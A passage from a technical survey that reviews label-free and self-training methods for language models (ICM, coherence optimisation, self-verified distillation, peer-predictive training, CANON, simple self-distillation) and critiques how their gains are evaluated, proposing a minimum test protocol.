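$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j).$$

The first sum is called mutual predictability. For each claim, ICM shows a pretrained model all the other labelled claims and records the probability the model assigns to that claim's label. The second sum counts contradictions, with $c = 1$ if two labels cannot both hold. The rules are that two different answers to one question cannot both be true, and that A cannot be better than B if B is better than A.

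In an example with three claims, the first is that someone who starts with 20 sweets and eats 2 a day for 4 days has 12 left. The second is that the same person has 14 left. The third is that someone who starts with 30 and eats 3 a day for 5 days has 15 left. The first and third claims follow from multiplying the daily amount by the number of days and subtracting the result from the starting number. The second follows from a mistaken rule that subtracts the daily amount and the number of days separately, since 20 − 2 − 4 = 14, and this rule would make the third claim false. The probabilities below are invented, and $\alpha$ is 50, the value that Wen and colleagues start with.

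| Labels for the three claims | Probability of each label, given the other two | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.43 | 0 | −21.7 |
| False, True, False | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | −0.72 | 0 | −36.1 |
| True, True, True | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | −1.82 | 2 | −93.0 |
| False, False, False | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | −1.94 | 0 | −96.9 |

The sum counts the one contradiction twice, once in each order. The correct labels score higher because the correct rule is more natural to the model. The mistaken rule is just as free of contradictions, so its labels would score higher if that rule were the more natural one. Calling every claim false also breaks no consistency rule, so only mutual predictability counts against it.

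With $\alpha = 50$, the contradiction lowers the score no more than a 0.04 fall in mutual predictability would. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues found that many contradictions remained when they relied on the score alone, so they added a step that repairs contradictions directly.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long for thousands of claims, so ICM builds the set gradually:

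1. It gives random labels to about eight claims.
2. It picks another claim, usually one linked to claims that already have labels, and gives it the label the model finds most probable. It can also pick a claim again to correct an earlier label.
3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries the consistent combinations for the two claims and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

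The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as $10/(1 + 0.99 \ln n)$ at step $n$, with a minimum of 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell only moderately.

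### Comparisons with gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on ICM's labels and compared them with the same models trained on other labels. The table gives accuracy on test claims.

| Task | Gold labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this TruthfulQA answer true? | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
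| Which Alpaca response is better? | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on all three tasks that had them. Before training, the models scored close to chance on those tasks. On Alpaca, a set of instructions with pairs of responses, ICM did better than human labels, but each human label came from a single annotator, while the test labels came from a majority of four.

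Of these experiments, the blog task comes closest to work that people cannot grade. Five annotators were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs, so training on their labels would have taught the model many mistakes. ICM reached about 80% without those labels. The researchers chose the task to simulate a skill in which models surpass people, and they could measure accuracy only because the bloggers had stated their gender. The result shows that a model can have knowledge that human annotators lack, but it does not provide a way to check the labels when nobody knows the correct answers.

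ICM fails when the model does not already have the intended concept. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, paired poems so that only one in each pair mentioned it, and had ICM label which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered. A model also has many concepts that resemble the intended one. Labels for "what most people believe" could be as coherent as labels for "what is true", and the score alone would not show which set the search had found.

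The results with larger models are mixed. Wen and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to label 5,000 pairs of responses with a version of ICM that replaces long prompts with fine-tuning. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained from Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. These scores came from a separate Anthropic reward model, so any bias in that model affects the comparison.

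For Claude 4 Sonnet, reward models trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average in direct tests than those trained with ICM. On two difficult test sets, one of them in mathematics, the reward model trained on human labels reached 66%, while most of the others were near chance. On those sets, human labels provided something that ICM could not elicit from the model.

### What the coherence theory proves

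Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work. They define coherence as the probability of a whole set of answers, built up one answer at a time:

$$\chi(y) = \sum_n \log_2 P(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

The negative of this number is roughly how many bits it takes to write the answers down in a code based on the model. Answers that follow one simple rule need few bits. Favouring them is a form of regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions so that a model does not merely memorise its training examples.

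Coherence is related to ICM's score but differs from it, so the theorems do not apply directly to ICM. In the sweets example, the probabilities imply a coherence of −0.96 for the correct labels and −2.96 for both the mistaken rule and calling everything true. Mutual predictability gives different scores to the mistaken rule and to calling everything true, because it predicts each label from all the others.

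The first main theorem limits how far accuracy on $N$ labelled training questions can differ from accuracy on all questions. With probability $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(y) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For answers that take 100 bits to describe, with $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 32 percentage points with 1,000 labelled questions and 10 points with 10,000. The theorem gives no limit when there are no labelled questions.

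A second theorem concerns which model should define the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy that is highest when the model's distribution is as close as possible to the one that generated the true answers. The result holds only for extremely small $\delta$. For 100-bit answers, $\log_2(1/\delta)$ must be far above 100. If it is 1,000, the limit guarantees almost nothing until there are about 2,000 labelled questions. They warn that the method with the highest lower limit is not necessarily the best in practice.

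Label-free training depends on a further step that remains a conjecture. Qiu and colleagues suggest that maximising coherence alone, with the right number of unlabelled questions, gives the same result as combining coherence with accuracy on labelled ones. They reason that the many examples the model learned from in pretraining take the place of the labels. They support the conjecture with a heuristic argument that relies on two approximations they have not proved.

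The argument also assumes that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to the source of the true answers. This is plausible for school mathematics, which appears often and mostly correctly in training text. It is much less plausible where the text repeats a misconception or contains little about the subject. In those cases the most coherent answers may be wrong, and the theory provides no way to detect this without labels.

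In an experiment on GSM8K, Qiu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer 100 questions, then repeatedly resampled some of the answers with others in the prompt. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round, which came at about round 20, averaged 45.9%. Part of the gap between 35.6% and 45.9% is luck, since the best of 40 noisy scores tends to overstate accuracy, but accuracy may also have declined after the peak. When every new answer depended only on the current ones, some runs collapsed, so the researchers drew half of the samples using the original prompt.

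Another experiment used Qwen3-0.6B to assess much harder mathematics written by GPT-5. Some solutions were honest attempts, and others were deliberately wrong but convincing. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones. However, honest solutions to related problems made each other more predictable than deceptive solutions made each other. Coherence can therefore reveal some errors even when the judging model is too weak to follow the solutions. These errors were deliberate, though, and a mistake that the writer makes consistently might not reduce this coherence.

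### Solutions that pass the model's own checks

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, have the model inspect its own solutions. For each question, it writes eight solutions and puts each through three checks:

- **Cycle consistency.** The model reads only the solution, guesses what question it answers, and then decides whether the guess matches the real question.
- **Factual errors.** It looks for false statements, miscalculations and faulty logic.
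- **Total correctness.** It works out its own reference solution and accepts the answer only if it is complete and at least 95% correct.

The model performs each of three checks five times, and a solution must pass all fifteen. The first solution to do so becomes an ordinary training example. The process does not run the code or use an answer key.

The questions came from OpenThoughts, a public collection, and included about 53,000 in mathematics, 26,000 in science and 9,000 in coding. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen3-4B.

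| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained without checks | Trained with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

The average gain was 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. The abstract's figures are twice as large because they add the gains on two benchmarks. The checks mattered most in coding, where training without them lowered accuracy. In science, training without them still produced more than half of the gain. The version without checks also selects among rollouts to some extent, because it drops unfinished solutions and samples at settings that favour likely tokens.

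The largest gain, to 69.3% on AIME 2026, is also the least certain. Lee and Liang built nine other training sets with fewer solutions or weaker checks, and the models trained on them scored between 60.3% and 64.0%. The 69.3% may be partly due to luck, since the test has only 30 problems. Lee and Liang also used labelled validation questions to choose checkpoints, so someone without any labels could not repeat the procedure exactly.

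Asking the model five times, with a single prompt, whether the solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, compared with 8.4 for the three checks. The three checks need four times as many calls, so their advantage could come from the extra calls as well as from the different questions.

Repeating a check removes only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If the model accepts a wrong solution 40% of the time and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it accepts the solution in all fifteen checks is about one in a million. If it shares the misconception behind the solution and accepts it 95% of the time, that chance rises to 46%, equal to that of a correct solution with the same acceptance rate. Cycle consistency doesn't help, because a wrong solution that ends with 14 sweets still answers the sweets question.

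Lee and Liang do not report how many of the accepted solutions were correct. The checks do not require a short answer, so they could in principle be applied to an essay or a legal argument. But every benchmark in the experiments has answers or tests that can show whether a response is correct, so the results do not show how well the checks work on such texts.

### Learning from other models

A second model may reveal mistakes that the first one makes every time. Peer prediction, a technique from economics, uses one person's answers to assess another's when nobody knows the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen) and *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) apply it to language models.

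In Peer-Predictive Self-Training (PST), three models answer a question in turn, and each sees the earlier responses. The last response, $y_N$, replaces the majority answer, because its author has read all the others. For every earlier response $y_i$, the model that wrote it computes how much more probable that response makes the last one:

$$r_i = \log p_i(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p_i(y_N \mid x).$$

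The model then trains on its own response with weight $\sigma(-r_i/3)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $r_i$ is 6, the weight is 0.12, and if it is −3, the weight is 0.73. The last model trains on $y_N$ with full weight. The order changes every epoch.

Feng and colleagues' formula reinforces responses more strongly when they do not fit the final one, although they describe the larger weights as stronger corrections. Training on a response makes it more likely, so a model that answers 14 when the final answer is 12 learns more strongly to repeat 14. The useful part of the training may therefore be when each model takes its turn giving the final response. None of their comparisons tests whether the weights help by giving all responses equal weight and keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

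The reported gains are modest but fairly consistent. The table averages the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on three sets of mathematics problems, which were used for both training and testing.

| Training | SimulEq | MATH-500-Numeric | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 26.0 | 64.5 |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | 15.6 | 26.2 | 65.6 |
| PST | 18.6 | 28.1 | 68.8 |

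Feng and colleagues also present a proof that the models' abilities converge upwards. The proof assumes that the combined signal starts out better than any single model, and its equations contain no term that could lower a model's ability. It therefore cannot show that training avoids reinforcing a shared mistake.

Combining models can produce a worse reference than using one of them alone. A majority vote among the three untrained models was right on 25.8% of the MATH problems, while Qwen alone was right on 32.6%. The vote was also less accurate than Qwen on the other two sets. A final model that reads the other responses might do better than a vote, but the published tables do not give the accuracy of its responses.

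The benefit of a second model depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first, and the evidence on this is mixed. *CoRe*, which describes a method for training models together, reports that one model may solve a problem with an approach that fails for another. The method rewards correct answers, so its training signal shows which model succeeded. Feng and colleagues sampled several responses from one model and found that another model's probabilities were often better than the first model's own at picking out a correct response. This suggests that the models have different strengths, but it does not measure how often they give the same wrong answer. In Ding's small GPQA comparison, models from two companies shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

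PST also lets its models read one another's responses, which makes them less independent and can spread a majority's mistake, as happened in the medical experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. Collecting the responses separately would avoid this. A trainer could then use a small labelled sample to check whether two models give the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. For essays or research judgements, someone would first have to decide what counts as the same mistake, and PST's experiments don't help with that because they all use mathematics problems with numerical answers.

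## Testing whether the model has learned anything

When a model scores higher after training on its own answers, it may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before. Or it may just give its most common answers more often, finish more solutions before the length limit, or write more answers in a form the scoring program can read. On a test with 30 problems, the gain may also be due to chance. Few experiments on label-free training rule out all of these other explanations.

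### What the three measures of accuracy show

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of rollouts and training raises this to 95%. Pass@1 gains 35 points, but maj@32 and pass@32 barely change because the majority answer was already right and 32 rollouts almost always included a correct one. Sharpening should therefore raise pass@1 alone. Maj@32 rises only when the correct answer overtakes a wrong one as the most common, and pass@32 rises when the model starts to solve problems it had hardly ever solved.

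By this standard, CANON did more than sharpen. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 before and after training on each benchmark's own questions.

| Benchmark | Problems | maj@32 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 83 | 83.1 → 85.5 | 85.5 → 90.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 → 60.0 | 56.7 → 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 43.3 → 46.7 | 46.7 → 63.3 |
| GPQA | 198 | 62.1 → 64.7 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 95.4 → 95.2 | 97.2 → 96.8 |

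Gkountouras and colleagues argue that concentrating on each question's existing answers could not, on average, correct a wrong majority or solve a problem that the model had never solved. But the evidence from majorities is weak. Across AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA, 19 majority answers changed from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. Thirty fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. The pass@32 evidence is stronger. On AMC and AIME 2024, eight problems went from no correct rollouts to at least one, and one went the other way.

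GPQA's flat pass@32 is weak evidence about ability either way, because a model that guessed at random among four options would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 32 attempts.

Even in mathematics, a model may be able to solve a problem that it failed in all 32 rollouts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 32 rollouts is 28%. If training raises the rate to 3%, that chance is 62%. On AMC, the untrained model failed ten problems in every rollout of two separate sets of 32. After training, it solved them in 2.5% of rollouts. These ten problems contributed only about 3% of the total gain in pass@1. Nearly half of the gain came from eleven problems that the model had already solved in up to a quarter of its rollouts before training.

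Gkountouras and colleagues also drew 64 rollouts per problem, because reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. CANON showed no such decline, and pass@64 on AMC rose from 86.7% to 94.0%. They note that the decline usually appears only beyond 64 rollouts, which they did not test.

The improvement from GATES looks more like sharpening. Averaged over the four mathematics benchmarks, pass@8 rose 7 points, from 54.3% to 61.3%, while maj@8 rose 15.2 points. Imitating every teacher rollout raised pass@8 almost as much, to 60.6%. Stein and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement came from making existing abilities more reliable.

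### Results on new problems

A model can raise its score on its training questions by memorising answers, so gains on other questions are more informative. After training on AMC, the CANON model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 7.0 points higher (95% interval 3.3 to 11.0), more than half of the 12.1-point gain from training on the AIME 2024 problems themselves. Its gain on GPQA was also clear (interval 2.8 to 7.2), but its gain on AIME 2025 could be due to chance.

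The most recent test is less encouraging. Gkountouras and colleagues used 29 problems from AIME 2026, which took place after the model's training data ended. Before training on either question set, the model's pass@1 was 36.1%. Training on AMC raised it to 37.1%, while training on the pool of 339 mathematics questions, which had added 9.2 points on AIME 2024, lowered it to 35.9%. After training on AMC, the model's majority answer was correct on two more problems than before. With so few problems, the results neither establish nor rule out that the gains on older tests came from questions the model had seen in pretraining. Gkountouras and colleagues checked their training questions for overlap with the tests, but that check does not cover the model's pretraining data.

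A second model, Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 128 questions from OmniMath, a collection of competition problems. It gained 9.2 points on those questions, 4.9 on harder ones from the same collection, 3.9 on GPQA and 0.6 on AMC. Its majority-vote accuracy on AMC fell from 86.8% to 79.5%. The training also helped on some new problems, but a trainer could not have predicted which ones from their subject alone.

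### Finishing before the length limit

CANON's tests stopped every answer at 4,608 tokens. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 usually writes more than that on hard problems. In *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025), the untrained model averaged 7,900 tokens per answer on AIME 2024, 7,400 on AIME 2025 and 4,800 on GPQA. The first two rows below come from the CANON experiments. The other rows give the untrained model's scores in the *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization* paper, in tests by researchers at Apple, and in the U-OPSD experiments.

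| Model | Token limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4,608 | 32.5 | 30.1 | 43.9 |
| After CANON | 4,608 | 44.6 | 35.8 | 54.6 |
| Untrained | Above 7,900 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 64.4 |
| Untrained | 128,000 | 61.3 | 44.6 | – |
| Untrained | 38,000 | 66.7 | 53.3 | – |

The untrained model did better with enough room to finish than the trained model did under CANON's limit, though prompts and sampling settings differ between the rows. On AIME 2024, the tight limit appears to lower the untrained model's score by at least 28 points, more than twice CANON's gain. The whole improvement could therefore come from the trained model finishing more of its answers within the limit.

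Other experiments show how much the token limit alone can affect a model's score. *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B solved 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with 4,096 tokens of reasoning and 14 with 8,192, a gain of 13 points without any training. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting the same model off at 2,048 tokens instead of 8,000 lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. Models also adapt to a limit during training. *PAEC* (2026) describes a model trained with a limit of 3,072 tokens that gradually wrote fewer answers that exceeded it.

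CANON's scores are weak evidence that unfinished answers were a common kind of failure. On AIME 2024, the untrained model's pass@32 and maj@32 were both 56.7%, so whenever at least one rollout was right, the most common answer was right too. If rollouts had often shared a wrong answer, it should have been the most common one on some of these questions. Unfinished rollouts aren't counted in the vote, which would explain why this never happened, but so would wrong answers that all differed. In one of the CANON training runs, on easier questions than AIME's, between 11% and 34% of responses reached the length limit.

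A general tendency to finish solutions probably explains only about 4 of the 10.5 points that CANON gained on AMC. The model gained roughly 4 points when the teacher was given solutions to unrelated questions, and also when Gkountouras and colleagues fine-tuned it on the shortest correct rollout for each of 70 AMC problems, which should teach brevity directly.

The other 6.5 points are harder to explain. CANON's teacher reads a solution to the same question that finished within the token limit, so it can steer the student towards a shorter solution. That would help the student more than unrelated solutions do, even if the student could already have solved the question with more tokens. The test at 3,072 tokens does not show whether the student learned to solve new problems or only to finish sooner. The lower limit reduced the untrained model's AMC score by 8.7 points and the CANON model's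 by 7.3, so both still needed the extra tokens. A test at 16,000 tokens or more would settle most of the question.

Li and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing 38,000 tokens when they tested U-OPSD, and the same model gained only about 2 points. Their method was different, but this result is the best available indication of how much similar training helps when the model has enough tokens to finish.

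U-OPSD's much larger gains came in non-thinking mode, but it is unclear whether the model learned something new or made more use of what it already knew. Qwen3-4B rose from 25.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 in that mode. Before training, the same model scored 74.2% in thinking mode, in which it writes far more. Li and colleagues report output lengths only for the run that failed with reverse KL, so their results do not show whether the successful models wrote longer solutions. Longer answers are also not always more accurate. In the study by Li and colleagues that diagnosed self-distillation with gold solutions, one version of the training made Qwen3-1.7B's answers 24% longer while accuracy fell from 34.0% to 32.7%.

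### Rewards that carry no information

Training can raise a score even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The CANON paper and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) add that deliberately wrong rewards also improved Qwen models. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

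This casts doubt on some of the most impressive label-free results, such as TTRL's 36.7-point gain with the same model on the same benchmark. The training setups differ, so subtracting 21.4 from 36.7 wouldn't show how much the votes contributed.

Random rewards are unrelated to the text, so every token's advantage is zero on average. A consistent change in the model has to come from some other part of the training. Researchers disagree about which part:

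- The clipping in GRPO may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the form of code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.
- Strong models may benefit whatever their family. Supporters of this view calculate that clipping is too weak to teach anything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output.

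The effect also depends on the model's stage of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2. Early ones barely improved even with gold labels, later ones improved with gold labels, and some from the middle phase of training reached high accuracy with random rewards. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which reports one run per figure, a model's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 78.7% with correct rewards but fell to 63.7% with a reward for format and to 47.7% with random rewards. A control run on another model therefore can't replace one run on the model under test.

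Gkountouras and colleagues treat their empty-context teacher, which gained less than one point, as a control of this kind. It is a weaker test than a random reward, because a teacher with an empty placeholder in its prompt makes almost the same predictions as the student. The loss is therefore small and the weights barely change, whereas random rewards produce updates of ordinary size. The teacher given an unrelated solution is a more demanding control, so its 3.9-point gain is the better baseline. CANON's gains on four model families are reassuring, although the controls cover only one model.

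### Simple Self-Distillation

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple removed the vote, the reward and the teacher in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026). They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They dropped only empty answers and single-line stubs, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the programs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, and five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

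A model's ordinary samples teach it nothing on average, but Simple Self-Distillation (SSD) does not use ordinary samples. It draws them at a changed temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more or less varied, and excludes unlikely tokens. If $p$ is the model's next-token distribution, $T$ the temperature and $S$ the set of tokens that remain, the student learns to match

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u \in S} p(u)^{1/T}} \quad \text{for } v \in S,$$

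and zero for all other tokens.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy process in which the model chooses one of several plausible routes and then takes three steps that each have only one right continuation. Before training, the model took the right continuation with probability 0.75 at each of those steps. After training on its own samples, that probability rose to 0.948, which raises the chance of getting all three right from 42% to 85%. Several options remained open at the choice of route. With the best temperature for each model, the chance of completing the whole process rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. The model already favoured the right tokens, and SSD removed the tail of unlikely mistakes even though nothing in the training identified which tokens were right.

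SSD raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@5 from 53.5% to 71.6%, a larger gain than in pass@1, without using any information about correctness. A rise in pass@k can therefore come from fewer slips during long solutions, so it does not show that the pseudo-labels taught the model anything.

Two further experiments support this account. Changing the untrained model's temperature moved its pass@1 only between 41.3% and 43.5%. And when Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2 without excluding any tokens, about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, but a model trained on them reached 48.1%. That figure somewhat overstates the model's performance, because it is the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and temperature, scored on the test itself. The fact that 62 of the 100 combinations beat the untrained model is better evidence.

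SSD does not improve everything. After the programming-only training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B often answered competition problems with a block of code. The headline gain of 12.9 points comes from only 131 problems. On an older set of 374, the gain was 8.5 points.

The same mechanism may have contributed to the results in GATES, which drew its teacher rollouts at a temperature of 0.5. At that temperature, a token with probability 0.9 is sampled about 98.8% of the time if the only alternative has probability 0.1. Training on the sampled text makes the student assign more probability to tokens that were already likely, whether or not the teacher read a useful document. LMSI hardly improved in the CANON experiments, where it imitated rollouts drawn at a temperature of 1. Running GATES at the same temperature of 0.5, but without documents or a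 vote, would measure this effect.

### Where labels come back in

A method can train without labels but still use them to choose which checkpoint to report. U-OPSD is the clearest case, because its main scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks. Reporting the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. If six checkpoints were equally good and each one's average score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best would look about 1.3 points better than it was, on average. That hardly affects a gain of 10.7 points, but it could account for much of the gain of about 2 points in thinking mode.

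In GATES, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the questions and supplied the reference answers for the held-out ones, so an error it shares with the model being tested counts as correct. The held-out questions passed the same agreement filter as the training questions, so the test leaves out cases where the teacher's answers were split.

Zhang and colleagues searched for good temperatures on LiveCodeBench v6, the same benchmark they used for their main result. Gkountouras and colleagues used a better procedure, though it still needed a few labels. They chose the learning rate using labels for 64 questions that were not part of the test, then kept that rate for every benchmark. They also trained for only one pass, so they had no checkpoint to select.

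### How much 30 or 50 questions can show

GATES raised the number of correct answers on its 50 held-out questions from 23 to 31. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +35 points. Both models answered the same questions, so the result could be more certain than that, depending on how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Stein and colleagues do not report these counts. Chance is an unlikely explanation if eight answers became right and none became wrong ($p = 0.008$), but a plausible one if twelve became right and four became wrong ($p = 0.08$).

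Each AIME has only 30 problems, which limits how much extra rollouts can reduce the uncertainty in a result. When Gkountouras and colleagues repeated their AIME tests with new rollouts, scores varied with a standard deviation of about one point. The interval for CANON's gain on AIME 2024 still extended about 7 points on either side, because a different set of 30 problems could have given a different result. With the same variation between problems, reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 175 problems, and reducing it to 2 points would take nearly 400.

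U-OPSD's result for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 shows how weak the evidence for learning can be. Li and colleagues describe 12 rollouts per problem on AIME and four on MATH500, but four rollouts on each of 500 problems cannot produce the model's reported MATH500 score of 93.87. All of the model's scores are consistent with three rollouts per problem. If three were used, the gain on AIME 2024 is an increase from 60 to 62 correct rollouts out of 90.

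### A minimum test

A trainer who wants to know whether label-free training worked needs labels for a few hundred questions, even if the training uses none. The following steps would address the main weaknesses of the published experiments:

1. **Set aside two labelled sets before training.** Use one to choose settings and decide when to stop, and the other for a single final test. The final set should have at least 175 problems that are not in the training set, some of them published after the model's training data ended.
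2. **Repeat the training.** Run it at least three times and report the average. Try a second model family, especially if the first is Qwen.
3. **Train controls on the same questions.** One should imitate unfiltered rollouts drawn at the same temperature, as SSD does. Another should use the full method with answers or solutions taken from other questions. A run with gold labels shows how much room for improvement remains.
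4. **Test at two length limits.** Use the training limit and one high enough for nearly all answers to finish. Report the average length and the share of unfinished answers for every model. *GlyphBench* (2026) shows why a high limit is not enough by itself: at 32,000 tokens, 22.6% of the untrained model's answers were still unfinished, compared with 6.5% after training.
5. **Check the worst case.** Count every unfinished answer from the untrained model as right and every one from the trained model as wrong. In *Is it RL or Data?*, GRPO kept a lead of at least 6 points over a rival method under this rule. On other tests, where 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers were unfinished, the paper draws no conclusion.
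6. **Report pass@1, maj@k and pass@k from the same rollouts.** Include how many questions changed in each direction and an interval that compares the models question by question.

If the gain disappears at the higher limit, the model has learned to write shorter answers, which may still be useful where tokens are expensive. If the control trained on unfiltered rollouts performs equally well, the vote added nothing. A gain that passes both checks on new problems is good evidence that the model learned something from the consensus, even if pass@k stays flat.
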